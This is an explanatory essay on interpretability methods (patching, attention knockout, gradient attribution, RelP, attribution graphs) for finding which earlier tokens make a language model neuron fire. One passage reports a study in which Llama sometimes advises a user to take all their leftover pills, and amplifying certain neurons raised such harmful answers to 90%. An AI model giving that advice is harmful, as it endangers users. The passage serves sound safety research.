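Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, studied the same problem for connections between a model's components. They call the three possibilities OR (either is enough), AND (both are needed) and ADDER (each contributes separately). The spread-out trigger is roughly an ADDER. In GPT-2 Small, removing one OR connection hardly changed the output. Removing two AND connections had about the same effect as removing one, while removing two ADDER connections had a much larger effect than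 removing one. These results are partly expected, because the researchers had sorted the connections by how they responded to removal and restoration. But the sorting didn't guarantee another of their findings, that OR connections mostly came from components with the same function.

Chen and colleagues also show that when we remove things one after another without putting them back, the order affects the result. If we remove "London" first, the neuron's activation changes little. If we then remove "BBC" as well, the neuron switches off, and we would name "BBC" as the trigger. If we had removed "BBC" first, we would have named "London" instead.

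These tests need a new run of the model for every change, so testing each token individually in a 500-token text takes about 500 runs. Gradient scores take less computation because they estimate the effect of every token from a single backward pass, but according to Chen and colleagues, gradient estimates of necessity miss OR connections altogether.

### Copying activations from one text to another

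Changing a word shows that it matters but not how its effect reaches the neuron. Activation patching, which the hackathon team used to find the neuron that predicts " an", can trace the route. It needs two texts of equal length, for example one with "London" and one with "Texas". We run the model on the "London" text and save its internal vectors. We then run it on the "Texas" text, but overwrite one chosen vector with its saved version, and measure how much of the neuron's activation returns:

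restoration = (patched − Texas) / (London − Texas)

Each term is the neuron's activation or pre-activation at "the". If the pre-activation is 1.3 for "London" and −2.2 for "Texas", a patch that raises it from −2.2 to 0.6 restores 2.8 of the 3.5 difference, or 80%.

Denoising copies a vector from the text where the neuron fires into the text where it doesn't, and tests whether the vector is sufficient to make the neuron fire. Noising copies in the opposite direction to test whether the vector is necessary. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still describes the two tests in these terms.

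Patching the residual stream at one position after each layer shows where the information is at that depth. In "She moved to London. Later the flat", patching the position of "London" should work in early layers. After a head has copied the information to the full stop, patching the full stop works instead, and patching "London" no longer helps much. This can reveal a relay position, which changing the text can't.

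Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, observed information moving between tokens in Laya, a 28-layer model that chooses between answer options. Each option has a name and a description, and the model computes its score for the option from the vector at a marker token placed in front. The researchers moved the names onto the wrong descriptions, which often made the model follow the name, and then replaced some of the resulting vectors with those from the original text. After layer 12, restoring the vectors at the names repaired 93% of the damage on one set of questions, while restoring those at the markers repaired 4%. After layer 20, the figures were 17% and 97%, so most of the information had moved from the names to the markers between those layers.

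Garg and Beck found a similar shift in a 10-layer model trained on number sequences. At the first layer, restoring a damaged position changed the score of the correct answer about 20 times as much as restoring an undamaged one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring an undamaged position had the larger effect.

A high restoration score can be uninformative about which earlier word or head was responsible. For example, patching the residual stream at "the" just below the neuron always restores the activation completely, because it contains the neuron's entire input.

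Patching the output of one attention head at "the" is more specific. It shows how much of the difference between the two texts passes through that head, but not which of the words it attended to were responsible. Other heads may also compensate for a disturbed one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which they made up for about 0.7 of the lost effect. If a head contributes 2.0 to a neuron's pre-activation, and heads in later layers that still come before the neuron make up 1.4 of it, the pre-activation drops by only 0.6.

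*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a vector patched from one text into another may be incompatible with the model's other activations on the second text. It recommends patching in unrelated vectors as a control and checking the results on new prompts. Setting a vector to zero is usually worse. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for these experiments, points out that zeroing pushes a model's activations outside their normal range.

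### Following the path from one head to one neuron

If we patch a head in layer 5, the change spreads to every later layer. Path patching separates the head's direct effect on a neuron in layer 20 from its effect through other heads and neurons.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced a procedure that first runs the model on each of the two texts. It then runs the model on the first text again, but replaces the output of the head under study with that head's output from the second text and holds every other head at its output from the first. It recomputes the MLP layers and normalisation, and records what reaches the chosen destination, here the neuron. Because the other heads are fixed, the result includes effects that pass through MLP layers but excludes any that pass through a second head.

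If we also hold the MLP layers and the normalisation scale fixed, only the direct path remains, and the effect is a simple dot product:

change in pre-activation = w_in · (head output, text 2 − head output, text 1) / σ

In the first example, the head contributed 2.0 with "London" and −1.5 with "Texas", so the direct effect of the swap through this head is −3.5. Apart from the scale, this is the difference between two of the head scores that Neo and colleagues calculated. This measure isolates one connection, but it leaves out any effect "London" has through relay positions or other heads.

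Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. The researcher lists the paths that are supposed to matter, feeds all the others with a different text, and calculates how much of the behaviour survives:

proportion explained = 1 − (average change with the listed paths intact) / (average change with none intact)

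Researchers used a model with two attention layers to test the usual account of induction heads, in which an induction head relies on an earlier head that reads only the previous token. On ordinary web text, the paths in this account explained only 28% of the induction heads' effect on the model's loss. Adding paths through other first-layer heads that read the same few tokens raised the figure to 49%. They concluded that words further back than the previous token also affect where an induction head reads.

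The same measure works for a neuron. To test a claim that three words make it fire, one can keep those words and the firing token, replace everything else, and see how much of the activation remains. Path patching is still used, for example in *HydraHead* (2026), which describes it as a way to see how one head contributes through another.

### Blocking attention

Attention knockout leaves the text unchanged but stops one position from attending to another. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) did this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* by setting the attention score between the two positions to minus infinity in every head of a layer. The softmax then turns that score into a weight of zero and redistributes the lost weight among the other positions.

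One experiment used about 1,200 prompts in each of two models, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model correctly completes with "Apple". Blocking attention from the last position to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the strongest effect in earlier layers. So information about the type of question reaches the last position before information about the subject.

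For a neuron, we would stop "the" from attending to "London" in every layer up to and including the neuron's own, then measure the activation at "the". Replacing "London" affects every route to the neuron, but blocking this attention removes only the direct route. If the information has already reached a full stop in between, "the" can still get it from there, and the activation may hardly change. Blocking attention in a single layer can also fail, because the information may have arrived in an earlier layer. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked attention in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. To block the indirect routes as well, we can stop every later position from attending to "London" in every layer below the neuron.

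Redundancy is a problem again when we block attention to a token, because the remaining tokens share the freed weight. In the text with "London" and "BBC", blocking "London" increases the attention on "BBC", which makes up for most of the loss, and the pre-activation falls only from 3.09 to 2.90. If we keep the attention weights fixed and set the copied value of "London" to zero, it falls to 1.19. This second test isolates the content that "London" supplies, while blocking also changes how much attention the other tokens receive. A researcher who ran only one of these tests could report that "London" accounts for either 6% or 61% of the pre-activation, depending on the test.

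In a November 2026 study, Khan and colleagues took 320 questions with misplaced option names, on which their finetuned version of Laya followed the name 66.9% of the time. When they blocked attention from each marker to its option's name in layers 14 to 17, this fell to 16.2%. Accuracy on the original questions barely changed, from 90.3% to 90.0%, so the blocking hadn't simply damaged the model. As a control, they blocked the markers' attention to the question, the text or the other options, one at a time. None of these changed how often the model followed the name by more than 5.9 points in any window of four layers.

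No single layer accounted for the full effect, although blocking layer 16 alone lowered the rate by 41.2 points. Removing any single head lowered it by at most 8.8 points. A head's attention to the name did not correlate with the effect of removing that head, which is further evidence against inferring causes from attention weights.

The experiment's layer numbers don't apply to a neuron in Llama or Qwen, because the experiment measured Laya's choice on artificial questions and Laya reads text in both directions. The numbers surprised the researchers, who had predicted in writing that Laya would read the names in the first third of its layers. Model families can also differ. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early attention layers contribute more than MLP layers to recalling facts in Qwen models, whereas earlier work on GPT-2 emphasised the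 MLP layers.

### A protocol for one neuron

1. Collect several dozen texts in which the neuron fires at the same common token, such as "the", and similar texts in which it doesn't. Keep the position of the firing token the same across each pair, end every text there, and set half of the pairs aside.
2. Shorten the context from the left, keeping the beginning-of-text token, and plot the activation at every length. Jumps in the curve suggest which words to test first.
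3. Replace whole sentences with matched ones of the same token length, then divide the sentences that matter into smaller parts. Use several alternatives for each part, and include some replacements that shouldn't matter.
4. Test the suspected triggers in both directions, by removing them together from texts in which the neuron fires and adding them to texts in which it doesn't. If single words have little effect, test pairs and groups that share a property.
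5. Patch positions layer by layer to find relay positions, then use path patching to find the heads that supply the neuron directly.
6. Stop the firing token from reading the triggers, and then stop all later positions from reading them. Compare the result with blocking the same number of other tokens.
7. Write down the claim, for example "fires at any word after several British spellings", and test it on the texts set aside. Report how much of the activation survives when only the named triggers and the firing token remain.

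## How do gradients divide a neuron's activation among earlier tokens, and how far back does it reach?

Gradients assign each token a positive or negative share of the neuron's activation without rerunning the model for every changed token. Adding up these shares by distance shows how far back in the text the activation comes from.

### Input attribution

A gradient is a list of slopes. Suppose a neuron fires at "the", and "London" comes earlier in the text. The gradient with respect to the embedding of "London" has one slope for each number in that embedding, which tells us how fast the activation would change if that number rose slightly. To get the token's input attribution, we multiply each number by its slope and add up the products:

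input attribution of token i = e(i) · ∂a/∂e(i)

Here e(i) is the embedding of token i, and a is the neuron's activation at the firing token. The result is positive if the token raised the activation and negative if it lowered it. Backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training, finds the slopes for every token in one pass.

These credits would be exact if the neuron depended linearly on the embeddings, as it does in the first worked example once we freeze attention and ignore normalisation. In that example, "London" gets a credit of +2.0, "the" gets +0.2, the words that the other heads read get +0.1 between them, and the beginning-of-text token gets nothing. The credits add up to 2.3, and adding the bias of −1.0, which belongs to no token, gives the pre-activation of 1.3 at "the".

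The credit of 2.0 compares "London" with an embedding of all zeros, which no real word has. Replacing "London" with "Texas" lowered the pre-activation by 3.5, because "Texas" has a negative score. We would estimate the effect of that swap by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two embeddings.

### Why plain gradients mislead

A slope measures how the output responds to a very small change in the input, and it can be almost zero even if the input matters a great deal. The sigmoid function, for example, rises from 0.5 at an input of 0 to 0.9975 at an input of 6, where its slope is only about 0.0025. Multiplying the slope by the input gives a credit of only 0.015, although the input raised the output by almost 0.5. Attention weights have the same problem, because when a head has nearly all its weight on one word, a slightly better or worse match changes the weight very little.

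Normalisation causes a different error. Suppose the residual stream has two entries, a 3 from one word and a 4 from another, and the neuron reads only the first. To keep the arithmetic simple, let normalisation divide the vector by its length, which is 5. The neuron then reads 3/5 = 0.6. A slightly larger first entry would raise this value, and a slightly larger second entry would lower it by making the vector longer. Multiplying each entry by its slope gives the first word a credit of +0.384 and the second a credit of −0.384, so the credits add up to zero even though the neuron reads 0.6.

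The credits cancel like this for any vector. Doubling every entry leaves the normalised vector the same, so scaling all the entries together has no effect, and slope times input, summed over the entries, must be zero. The slopes are correct, but we can't tell from them which word the 0.6 came from.

Gated neurons have the opposite problem, because their credits add up to too much. A gated neuron multiplies two readings, and the plain gradient gives each of them credit for the whole product, so credit doubles each time it passes through one. After five in succession, it is 32 times too large. Credit that passes only through the residual stream doesn't grow this way, so plain gradients give too much credit to indirect routes.

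### Integrated gradients

In 2017, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed replacing the single slope with an average of many. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline, such as embeddings of all zeros, and moves in a straight line to the real embeddings. It computes the slopes at points along the way and averages them:

credit of token i = [e(i) − e₀(i)] · (average of ∂a/∂e(i) along the line)

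Here e₀(i) is the baseline embedding of token i. In the sigmoid example, the line from 0 to 6 crosses the steep part of the curve, so the input gets credit for the whole rise of almost 0.5.

The credits of all the tokens add up to the difference between the neuron's activation on the real text and its activation on the baseline. This property is called completeness. It guarantees a weaker property called sensitivity, which means that if only one input differs from the baseline and this changes the activation, that input gets nonzero credit.

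The choice of baseline affects which words can get credit. Instead of zeros, we could use the embeddings of a matched text in which "Texas" replaces "London". Every word that the two texts share would then have e(i) − e₀(i) = 0 and get no credit, even if the neuron couldn't fire without it. These credits explain why the neuron fires in one text and not in the other, whereas credits relative to zero are meant to account for the whole activation.

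Integrated gradients takes more computation, because each point on the line needs its own backward pass, and too few points give an inaccurate average. Most of the points also don't correspond to any possible text. For example, a vector halfway between zero and the embedding of "London" is not the embedding of any word, and a model's response to it may reveal little about its normal behaviour. According to Arora and colleagues, researchers have found that the method is noisy on deep models and that accurate results take a lot of computation.

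### RelP and the half rule

Another way to handle the nonlinear steps is to remove them before taking the gradient. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) does this with rules from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older family of methods that pass credit back through a network one layer at a time. The rules are meant to keep total credit the same at every layer. Arora and colleagues independently developed the same approach and were the first to apply it to individual neurons.

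RelP, short for relevance patching, first runs the model normally on the text and records the values it computes. It then works backward through the model, treating some of those values as constants.

| Step in the model | What RelP does on the way back |
|---|---|
| Normalisation, x / σ | Holds σ fixed |
| SiLU, z × sigmoid(z) | Holds sigmoid(z) fixed |
| Attention, weight × copied value | Holds the weight fixed |
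| Gate × up reading | Gives each factor half the credit |

With σ fixed at 5, the first word in the two-word example gets the full 0.6 and the second gets nothing. The third rule freezes attention. RelP changes only the backward pass, so the activation stays the same.

The fourth rule, the half rule, prevents the doubling in gated neurons. Take the neuron from the earlier example, with a gate reading of 3 and an up reading of 2. The sigmoid of 3 is about 0.953, so the activation is 0.953 × 3 × 2 = 5.72. With the sigmoid held fixed, slope times input credits the gate reading with 5.72 and the up reading with another 5.72, which makes 11.43 in total. The half rule gives each reading 2.86, so the credits add up to the activation. (If the sigmoid is free to vary, the gate reading gets even more from the plain gradient, about 6.53.)

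Arora and colleagues prove that this doubling occurs in general. Once the sigmoid is fixed, doubling the input to a gated layer doubles both readings and so quadruples the output. By a theorem of Euler's, the products of slope and input then add up to exactly twice the output, so halving each product corrects the total.

Each reading's credit then passes back to the words that produced that reading. If three British words each contributed 1 to the gate reading and "the" supplied the whole up reading, each British word gets 0.95 and "the" gets 2.86. In a model without biases, the credits of all the tokens add up to the neuron's activation, however many layers lie between the tokens and the neuron.

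The equal split is a convention, but it has some justification because integrated gradients with a zero baseline also splits a simple product equally. For the real gated neuron, including the curve of the SiLU function, integrated gradients assigns about 3.1 to the gate reading and about 2.6 to the up reading. RelP comes close to this with a single backward pass.

The credits don't predict what would happen if the text changed, because RelP's simplified model matches the real model exactly on the original text but can be far off on any other. Suppose the gate reading would be −3 without the text's British words. The gate would close, and the real activation would be about −0.3. The simplified model keeps the sigmoid fixed at 0.953, so it would give −5.72.

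Credit and effect also differ when two triggers are redundant. In the earlier text with both "London" and "BBC", each name gets a credit of 1.89, but replacing either one lowered the pre-activation by only 0.19.

### Tests on model outputs

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested how well gradients estimate real effects by comparing them with the results of activation patching. They used 100 pairs of prompts with a simple pattern, such as "Then, John and Mary went to the shop. John gave a book to", which should be completed with "Mary". The second prompt of each pair swapped the two names. They measured how much each part of the model contributed to the preference for one name over the other.

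The gradient method they tested, attribution patching, estimates the effect of a replacement as follows:

estimated effect = (vector from second prompt − vector from first prompt) · gradient

RelP uses the same formula but computes the gradient by its own rules. For the outputs of MLP layers in GPT-2 Large, estimates from plain gradients had almost no correlation with the real effects (0.006), while RelP's estimates had a correlation of 0.956. RelP was also more accurate in a range of other models, with up to 7 billion parameters.

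The improvement was smaller for the outputs of attention layers, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest that better rules for attention might help. This matters for input attribution because credit can reach an earlier token only through attention.

Arora and colleagues tested whether RelP picks out the neurons that matter for a model's grammar. After "The secretaries near the cars", Llama 3.1 8B should prefer "have" to "has". The researchers scored every neuron for its contribution to the preference for the correct verb, using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns. They then kept only the highest-scoring neurons, fixed all the others at their average activations, and measured how much of the preference survived on 40 new pairs:

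faithfulness = [m(kept neurons) − m(none)] / [m(full model) − m(none)]

Here m is the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one, and "none" means that every neuron is set to its average activation. If m is 4.0 in the full model, 0.5 with no neurons kept and 3.8 with the chosen ones kept, faithfulness is (3.8 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5), or about 0.94.

With about 200 neurons, faithfulness was close to 1. This is a very small selection, since the model has about 459,000 neurons and the study counted each one separately at every position in the sentence. Fixing those 200 at their averages and leaving the rest alone removed nearly all of the preference. RelP needed one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten and did worse in almost every comparison.

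An earlier result looked much less favourable to neurons. In Pythia 70M, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues needed roughly 1,500 neurons to explain half of the model's behaviour on a similar task, while about 100 sparse autoencoder features explained most of it. Arora and colleagues point out that previous work of this kind used the entries of an MLP layer's output vector instead of the hidden units inside the layer. In Llama, switching to the hidden units reduced the number needed about 100-fold.

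Plain gradients sometimes work as well as RelP. On a benchmark that scores whole attention heads and MLP layers in Llama 3.1, RelP and a method based on plain gradients both had an average error of 0.08, and a method based on integrated gradients had 0.10. RelP has a clearer advantage when researchers score individual neurons or work with the residual stream.

All of these tests concern the credit that a model's parts receive for its output. Input attribution applies the same rules to a different part of the model, giving earlier tokens credit for a neuron's activation. Success in the first use makes success in the second more likely but doesn't establish it. A direct test would rank the earlier tokens by their credit, replace the top few with matched words, and compare the fall in the neuron's activation with the fall after replacing low-ranked or random tokens.

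Arora and colleagues came closer to this by scoring connections between pairs of neurons. They started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and kept only the strongest connections among them. The connections selected with RelP preserved more than 80% of the verb preference, again more than those selected with integrated gradients. The best results came from counting only a neuron's direct effect on another, excluding effects that pass through further MLP layers. For a distant word, those layers can't be ignored, because a neuron at a relay position may have changed the word's information on the way.

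### How much of the credit is nearby

Reading a neuron from its maximum-activating examples, or from the next tokens it promotes, assumes that what happens at the firing token is enough to describe it. In *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues call this assumption locality bias. They propose describing each neuron by an attribution profile instead, which has two parts. One is the neuron's input attribution to every earlier token. The other is its contribution to the scores of possible next tokens, at its own position or a later one:

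output contribution = a × ∂(score of the next token)/∂a

Both parts use RelP's rules for the gradient.

To find out how local neurons are, the researchers chose 128 neurons at random from each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They used the first 128 tokens of each of the first 1,000 documents in FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. For each neuron, they found the 20 excerpts with the strongest positive activation and the 20 with the strongest negative activation, and calculated the input attribution of every token. They then measured the nearest tokens' share of the attribution.

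The eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's firing well only in the first three layers, and less and less well in later ones. So in most of the model's layers, a display of the token where a neuron fires and the few words before it will often leave out much of what made the neuron fire.

The experiment doesn't show that the missing credit lies very far back. Eight tokens are only about five or six English words, so a trigger in the previous sentence would be outside that range. For comparison, if the credit for an activation halfway through a 128-token excerpt were spread evenly over all earlier tokens, the nearest eight would hold about an eighth of it.

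Negative credits also make such shares harder to interpret. Suppose the eight nearest tokens get a total of +6 and the more distant ones get −4, for an activation of 2. The nearby tokens then have 300% of the net credit, or 60% if we ignore the signs. Both percentages are correct, but a reader would draw different conclusions from them.

The effects on later tokens show the reverse pattern. For 100 documents, the researchers calculated how much every neuron contributed to the score of the correct next token at each position, then located the top contributor in each layer. In the first layer, the top contributor was at an earlier position more than half the time. In later layers, it was more often at the position where the model made the prediction.

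Early neurons have few attention layers before them to bring in distant words, but many after them to carry their output to later positions. Neurons near the end of the model have many attention layers before them and few after, so they can draw on the whole text but mostly affect the next word.

In another experiment, Arora and colleagues studied a prompt in which the user complains about "ridiculous" advice and then asks about their leftover pills. The model sometimes recommends taking all the pills at once. The researchers grouped neurons with similar attribution profiles across about 150 variants of the prompt, and these profiles linked one group of 23 neurons to the word "ridiculous." Doubling the activations of these neurons raised the share of harmful answers from 28% to 90%, and setting them to zero lowered it to 12%. The evidence for the link to "ridiculous" comes from the attribution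 credits, and the intervention confirms only that the neurons affect the answer.

### The beginning-of-text token

In the later layers of Llama, most of a neuron's input attribution goes to the beginning-of-text token. Arora and colleagues suspect that this happens because the token receives heavy attention. Even if the values copied from it are small, large attention weights in many heads can make its total attribution large.

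They therefore left the first token out of all their profiles. This is reasonable if the aim is to find which words matter, because a head copies the same information from that position in every text.

However, the weight on the first token varies from text to text. Suppose a head normally gives it a weight of 0.9, and the value copied from it adds −2.0 to a neuron's pre-activation per unit of weight. The first token then lowers the pre-activation by 1.8. In a text with many British words, the head gives those words most of its attention, and the weight on the first token falls to 0.2, so the first token lowers the pre-activation by only 0.4. The British words have therefore raised the pre-activation by 1.4, even if nothing copied from them affects the neuron.

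Input attribution with frozen attention would assign −0.4 to the first token and zero to the British words. Leaving out the first token would then remove the only sign that the head affected the neuron's activation. It isn't known how often neurons work like this, but the large credits on the first token are a reason to check.

Leaving out the first token also changes the other tokens' shares. If the first token has 60% of the credit, the eight nearest tokens have 10%, and the rest have 30%, then leaving out the first raises the share of the nearest eight from 10% to 25%. The remaining credits no longer add up to the activation, so they describe only how the remaining tokens compare with each other.

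### What the experiment could miss

Excerpts of 128 tokens exclude any trigger further back, as do the 64-token excerpts that Bills and colleagues used for GPT-2 XL. Such short excerpts may make neurons look more local than they are in ordinary use, where models read thousands of tokens.

The excerpts were also the openings of web pages, which contain titles and introductions. For each neuron, the researchers looked only at the strongest activations, using at most 40 of the about 128,000 tokens in the 1,000 excerpts. A neuron might need a rare combination of nearby words to reach its maximum but respond weakly to the general topic the rest of the time. The top examples would then miss its response to the topic.

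Frozen attention is a more basic limit, because it could bias the result in either direction. It omits the influence of words on where a head attends, and those words may be distant or nearby. In the induction example, one such nearby word is the current token, which the head matches against earlier text.

### Measuring reach by changing words

We can measure how far back a model's units respond without gradients or frozen attention, by swapping words and recording what changes. Skrill and Norman-Haignere (2023), in *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows*, did this with the smallest GPT-2 model. They took sequences of 600 words from a collection of American English, without punctuation or capital letters. They replaced one word at a time with another that was likely in the same place, and recorded how much each unit's activation changed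 at every later position:

influence at distance d = average of |a(original) − a(swapped)|, measured d words after the swap

They divided the result by its value at distance zero, where the swap always had the largest effect. The units were apparently entries of each layer's output vector, not hidden units of an MLP layer, so the results apply to neurons only indirectly.

A word's influence fell steeply with distance in every layer, but more slowly in later ones. The best description of the curve was a mixture of two parts:

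influence(d) ≈ c × (d + 1)^(−p) + (1 − c) × e^(−qd)

The first part, a power law, falls quickly and then levels off, so it has a long tail. The second part, an exponential, shrinks by the same factor with every word. c is the power law's share at distance zero, and p and q determine how fast the two parts fall.

All three numbers shifted toward longer reach in deeper layers. The median of q fell from 4.4 in layer 2 to 0.7 in layer 6, so after a single word the exponential part drops to about 1% of its original size in layer 2 but only to half in layer 6. The median of p fell from about 1.0 in layer 3 to 0.5 in layer 12. At a distance of 100 words, the power-law part keeps less than 1% of its original size in layer 3 but roughly 9% in layer 12. The median of c rose from 0.11 in layer 1 to 0.27 in layer 11.

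These numbers may seem to conflict with ADAG's finding, since even in late layers the nearest words matter most. But there are many more distant words than near ones. With c = 0.25, p = 0.5 and q = 0.7, which are close to the values for GPT-2's later layers, a word 50 positions back has only 3.5% of the influence of the current word. Adding up the curve gives 1.7 for the eight preceding words and 3.5 for the 91 words before those. The distant words together have about twice the influence of the near ones, although each of them has little. (This is only a rough comparison, because the effects of separate swaps need not add up.)

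The same study found that later layers partly follow the structure of sentences. Skrill and Norman-Haignere joined five unrelated sentences of 12 words each and again removed all punctuation. In late layers, a word's influence dropped when the next sentence began, by more than distance alone would explain. Early layers showed almost no drop of this kind. The late-layer drop also occurred in natural paragraphs but was smaller, probably because neighbouring sentences are about the same thing. A fixed window of eight tokens is therefore a crude measure for late layers, since two words at the same distance can have different influence depending on where a sentence ends.

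The researchers found that influence also reached further back in the deeper layers of LLaMA, a larger model. In a GPT-2 model with random weights, influence was the same at every distance except zero. Attention can therefore reach the whole text before training, and training teaches the model to favour nearby words.

The word swaps probably underestimate the reach of context neurons, because they changed only one word at a time and always replaced it with a likely word. A neuron that responds to the language of the text, for example, would probably not react to such a swap, because the other 599 words would still be English.

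Cutting the text from the left avoids that problem because it removes all the distant words at once. *Neuron to Graph* used this method, averaging over 100 neurons per layer, and found that neurons in later layers need more context. Three methods with different weaknesses therefore give the same result, that reach grows with depth.

*Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) used conductance, a relative of integrated gradients, to measure how much each input word contributes to the model's prediction through each layer. The most recent words contributed most, increasingly so in later layers. This seems to suggest a shorter reach, but the study measured contributions to predicting the next word, not to a neuron's activation. It also used windows of only ten words, so it couldn't have detected contributions from further back.

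An average for a whole layer also hides large differences between its units. *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) studied how preceding text affects individual units in LSTMs, an earlier type of network without attention, by replacing or shuffling that text. It cites a 2018 finding that LSTM language models used up to 200 preceding tokens, but that exact word order mattered only for the most recent 50.

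*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of Pythia 160M, learning a coefficient for how strongly each of 16,384 features persists along the text. With training texts of 512 tokens, the median coefficient was 0.15, and 5% of the features had a coefficient above 0.5. With texts of 32 tokens, the median was 0.12, and 5% were above 0.39. This spread suggests that the same layer contains both short-range and long-range units, although these are features rather than neurons, and persisting along a text is different from depending on a distant word.

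The averages in *Neuron to Graph* were smooth too, but individual neurons typically showed sudden jumps like the one at "idae". How far back such a trigger lies can vary from text to text, so a neuron has no fixed reach.

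## Why did attention select those tokens?

If we freeze attention, we can trace which words supplied a neuron's input, but not why the attention heads read from those words. The cause may be a different word, such as the one at which the neuron fires.

The head in the first worked example gives "London" and the beginning-of-text token a weight of 0.5 each. For the neuron at "the", the value copied from "London" scores 4 and the other value scores 0, so the head contributes 0.5 × 4 = 2.0. The attention score is the match between query and key, before the exponential turns it into a weight. If the current word were "near" instead of "the", and this raised the attention score of "London" by ln 9 (about 2.2), "London" would get nine times the weight of the other token, so the weights would be 0.9 and 0.1.

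| Current token | Weight on "London" | Head's contribution | Credit to "London" | Credit to current token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| "near" | 0.9 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 |

The copied value of "London" is the same in both texts, so the extra 1.6 comes entirely from changing the current word. But freezing attention attributes the whole 3.6 to "London" and none of it to "near". RelP has the same limitation because it also holds the attention weights fixed.

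Plain gradients don't solve the problem, even if we let the weights vary. At a weight of 0.9, the head's contribution rises by 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36 per unit of attention score, so the gradient predicts that raising the score by ln 9 adds about 0.8. At a weight of 0.5, the slope is 1.0 and the prediction is about 2.2. The true change is 1.6. Neither slope shows which property of "near" matched which property of "London".

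### An attention score as a sum of pairs

An attention score multiplies something at the current position t by something at the earlier position s:

score(t, s) = x_tᵀ M x_s

The matrix M combines the query matrix W_Q, the key matrix W_K and the scaling. Suppose we can write the residual stream at the current position as a sum of parts, q₁ + q₂ + …, and the stream at the earlier position as k₁ + k₂ + …. We can then multiply out the product, as with two brackets in school algebra:

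score = sum over i and j of qᵢᵀ M kⱼ

Each term belongs to one pair of parts, and the terms add up exactly to the score. The score of 2.2 for "London" at "near" might break down like this:

| | "Place name" at "London" | Everything else at "London" |
|---|---|---|
| "Preposition of place" at "near" | +2.0 | +0.1 |
| Everything else at "near" | +0.3 | −0.2 |

The head attends to "London" because a preposition of place matches a place name. If we remove the preposition part from the query, the score drops to 0.1 and the head's contribution to 2.1. If we remove the place part from the key instead, the contribution drops to 1.9. Either removal cancels roughly the whole increase of 1.6, so we need a convention to divide the credit between the two words, as we do for the two readings of a gated neuron.

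In practice, the parts are usually features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from the residual stream. With 100 active features at each position, a single attention score involves 10,000 pairs of features. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* suggests that for most heads, most of these pairs only add noise that hardly affects the attention weights.

Many current models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. The expansion still works, but M then depends on the distance between the two tokens, so the score partly does too.

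### What attribution graphs leave out

An attribution graph traces how a model arrived at one prediction on one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built such graphs in *Circuit Tracing* for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, and for a smaller 18-layer model. They trained a set of features to reproduce the output of the MLP layers. The nodes are mainly the active features and the input tokens, and each connection shows how much one node adds to another's pre-activation.

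Ameisen and colleagues froze the attention weights and the normalisation scale so that these contributions would add up exactly. The graphs therefore show the information that heads copy between positions, but not why the heads read where they do. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) criticises several other feature-tracing methods for the same omission.

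One of their prompts mentions visiting Aunt Sally and later breaks off after a second "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally", and the graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to this answer. The graph leaves out the first "Aunt", although that word presumably distinguishes "Sally" from any other name in the text. In another prompt, Haiku has to choose the year World War II ended from three options. The graph connects the letter B to the answer "B", but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year.

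Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts of this kind. Frozen attention works better when choosing a position isn't the main step. Across pairs of features, the influence shown in the graphs had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much the later feature changed when the researchers removed the earlier one.

Arora and colleagues built such graphs for Llama 3.1 8B from MLP neurons instead of learned features, again with frozen attention. Their traces can therefore show that information from "Dallas" reached a neuron, but not why an attention head read from "Dallas".

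### Query-key attributions

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues filled this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025) by writing each attention score as a sum of terms, one for each pair of features. They call these terms query-key attributions and list them by size for any head and any two positions.

They also need to know which heads to examine. For each connection in a graph, they calculate how much of it each head carries:

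head loading = attention weight × a_s × a_t × (v_t · W_O W_V v_s)

Here a_s and a_t are the activations of the earlier and later features, and v_s and v_t are their directions. For a neuron, the corresponding number is the head's term in the pre-activation sum. Kamath and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders at every layer, so each connection crosses only one layer and can't pass through a chain of heads.

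In the Aunt Sally example, the important heads combined two matches, one for names in general and one for names of aunts and uncles in particular. The researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only from the keys of these heads, leaving the copied values unchanged. Haiku stopped answering "Sally" and predicted common aunt names instead.

This required changing roughly 3% to 10% of the model's attention heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when the researchers held the attention weights of all other heads fixed, probably because those heads could no longer compensate for the change.

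In a clearer case, the current token determines where the heads read. Kamath and colleagues asked Haiku to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?" It answered "Yes", and when they replaced "yellow" with "red", it answered "No". They found no clear evidence that the model first works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with the colour in the question, as they had expected.

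Tracing back from "Yes" led to a feature for plausible properties of things, and from "No" to a feature for statements that don't fit together. Each was active in only one of the two prompts. Both received strong input from the word "banana", mostly through general noun features and partly through features for bananas. Those inputs differed slightly between the prompts, but not in a way that explained the opposite answers.

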